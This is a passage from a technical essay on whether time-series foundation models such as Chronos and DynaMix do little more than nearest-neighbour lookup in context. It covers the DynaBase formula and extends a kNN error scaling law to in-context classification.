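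They conclude that the transformers do more than parrot the context, which is true if parroting means copying a single stretch. But counting what followed every earlier visit to the same state is a nearest-neighbour vote among all the exact matches, so the 1/L rate isn't evidence against lookup in general. The transformers' predictions also depended on more past values when the system had a higher dimension, although the transformers received only one variable. This is harder to explain with a fixed kNN classifier, because the transformers seem to have inferred from the context how long a stretch to compare.

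A model's learning curve may also stop following any power law because of the model's context length. Chronos can use at most 512 values. *Time Series Foundation Models on the Edge* (2026) reports that no tested model improved its overall score beyond its training context length, and that eight of nine architectures got worse. The exponent should therefore be fitted only within that length.

Longer contexts could also help a model recognise what kind of process it is forecasting. *Why Do Time Series Models Need Long Context Windows?* (2026) proposes testing this by giving a model the latest 24 values and an older stretch that ends two weeks before them. Because of the gap, a benefit from the older stretch can't easily come from an unbroken long-range pattern. It could still come from lookup, because the older stretch may contain a close match to the latest values.

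### A stronger nearest-neighbour baseline

Hemmer, Plaswig and Durstewitz (2026), in *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems*, simplified DynaMix step by step until they had a nearest-neighbour formula with one or two adjustable numbers. They call it DynaBase. In the version with one number, α, the next state is

next state = (what followed the nearest neighbour) + α · (current state − nearest neighbour)

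Suppose the current state is 5.2 and the nearest earlier state is 5.0, which was followed by 6.0. With α = 0, the forecast is 6.0, as in parroting. With α = 1, it is 6.2, because the formula copies the change instead of the value. If α is slightly above 1, small differences grow at each step, as they do in a chaotic system.

Hemmer and colleagues prove that with α = 0, every forecast ends in a repeating cycle, so parroting can't produce true chaos. Zhang and Gilpin agree that parroted forecasts repeat, but point out that a long enough copy still has many of the statistical properties of chaos.

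Hemmer and colleagues fitted α on 54 chaotic systems. Its typical value was about 1.01 when fitted to long-run behaviour, but below 1, closer to parroting, when fitted to next-step error. With contexts of 2,000 values, DynaBase generally did better than parroting, Chronos and DynaMix.

The formula still looks up a single neighbour at each step, so a foundation model that beats parroting may also be doing little more than lookup. The result suggests that DynaMix works in much the same way, but a simplified model can match the original's accuracy without sharing its mechanism.

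### From numbers to labels

To apply the law to classification, we must replace distance with the chance of a wrong label. Suppose every input has one correct label and a smooth boundary separates the classes. The nearest example can have the wrong label only if the query is about as close to the boundary as to that example. The share of such queries is roughly proportional to the distance to the nearest example, so the error of kNN with k = 1 should also fall as N^(−1/d), where N is the number of labelled examples.

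Several things can change this result. If there is a gap between the classes, the error falls much faster once neighbours are closer than the width of the gap. Ambiguous inputs leave some error that no number of examples can remove. The argument doesn't apply to rules such as parity, where nearby strings often have different labels. With many classes, the start of the curve mainly reflects which classes the examples include. d is now the dimension of the embeddings, so it depends on the encoder. In retrieval ICL, N is the pool size, not the prompt size.

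Nobody seems to have tested this version of the law on ICL, but it suggests caution about text-classification curves that appear to level off. If d is 10, no inputs are ambiguous and a nearest-neighbour classifier has a 20% error rate with 100 examples, its error would fall to about 16% with 1,000 examples and 13% with 10,000. On an ordinary plot, that curve would look almost flat, even though the classifier was still improving at the predicted rate.
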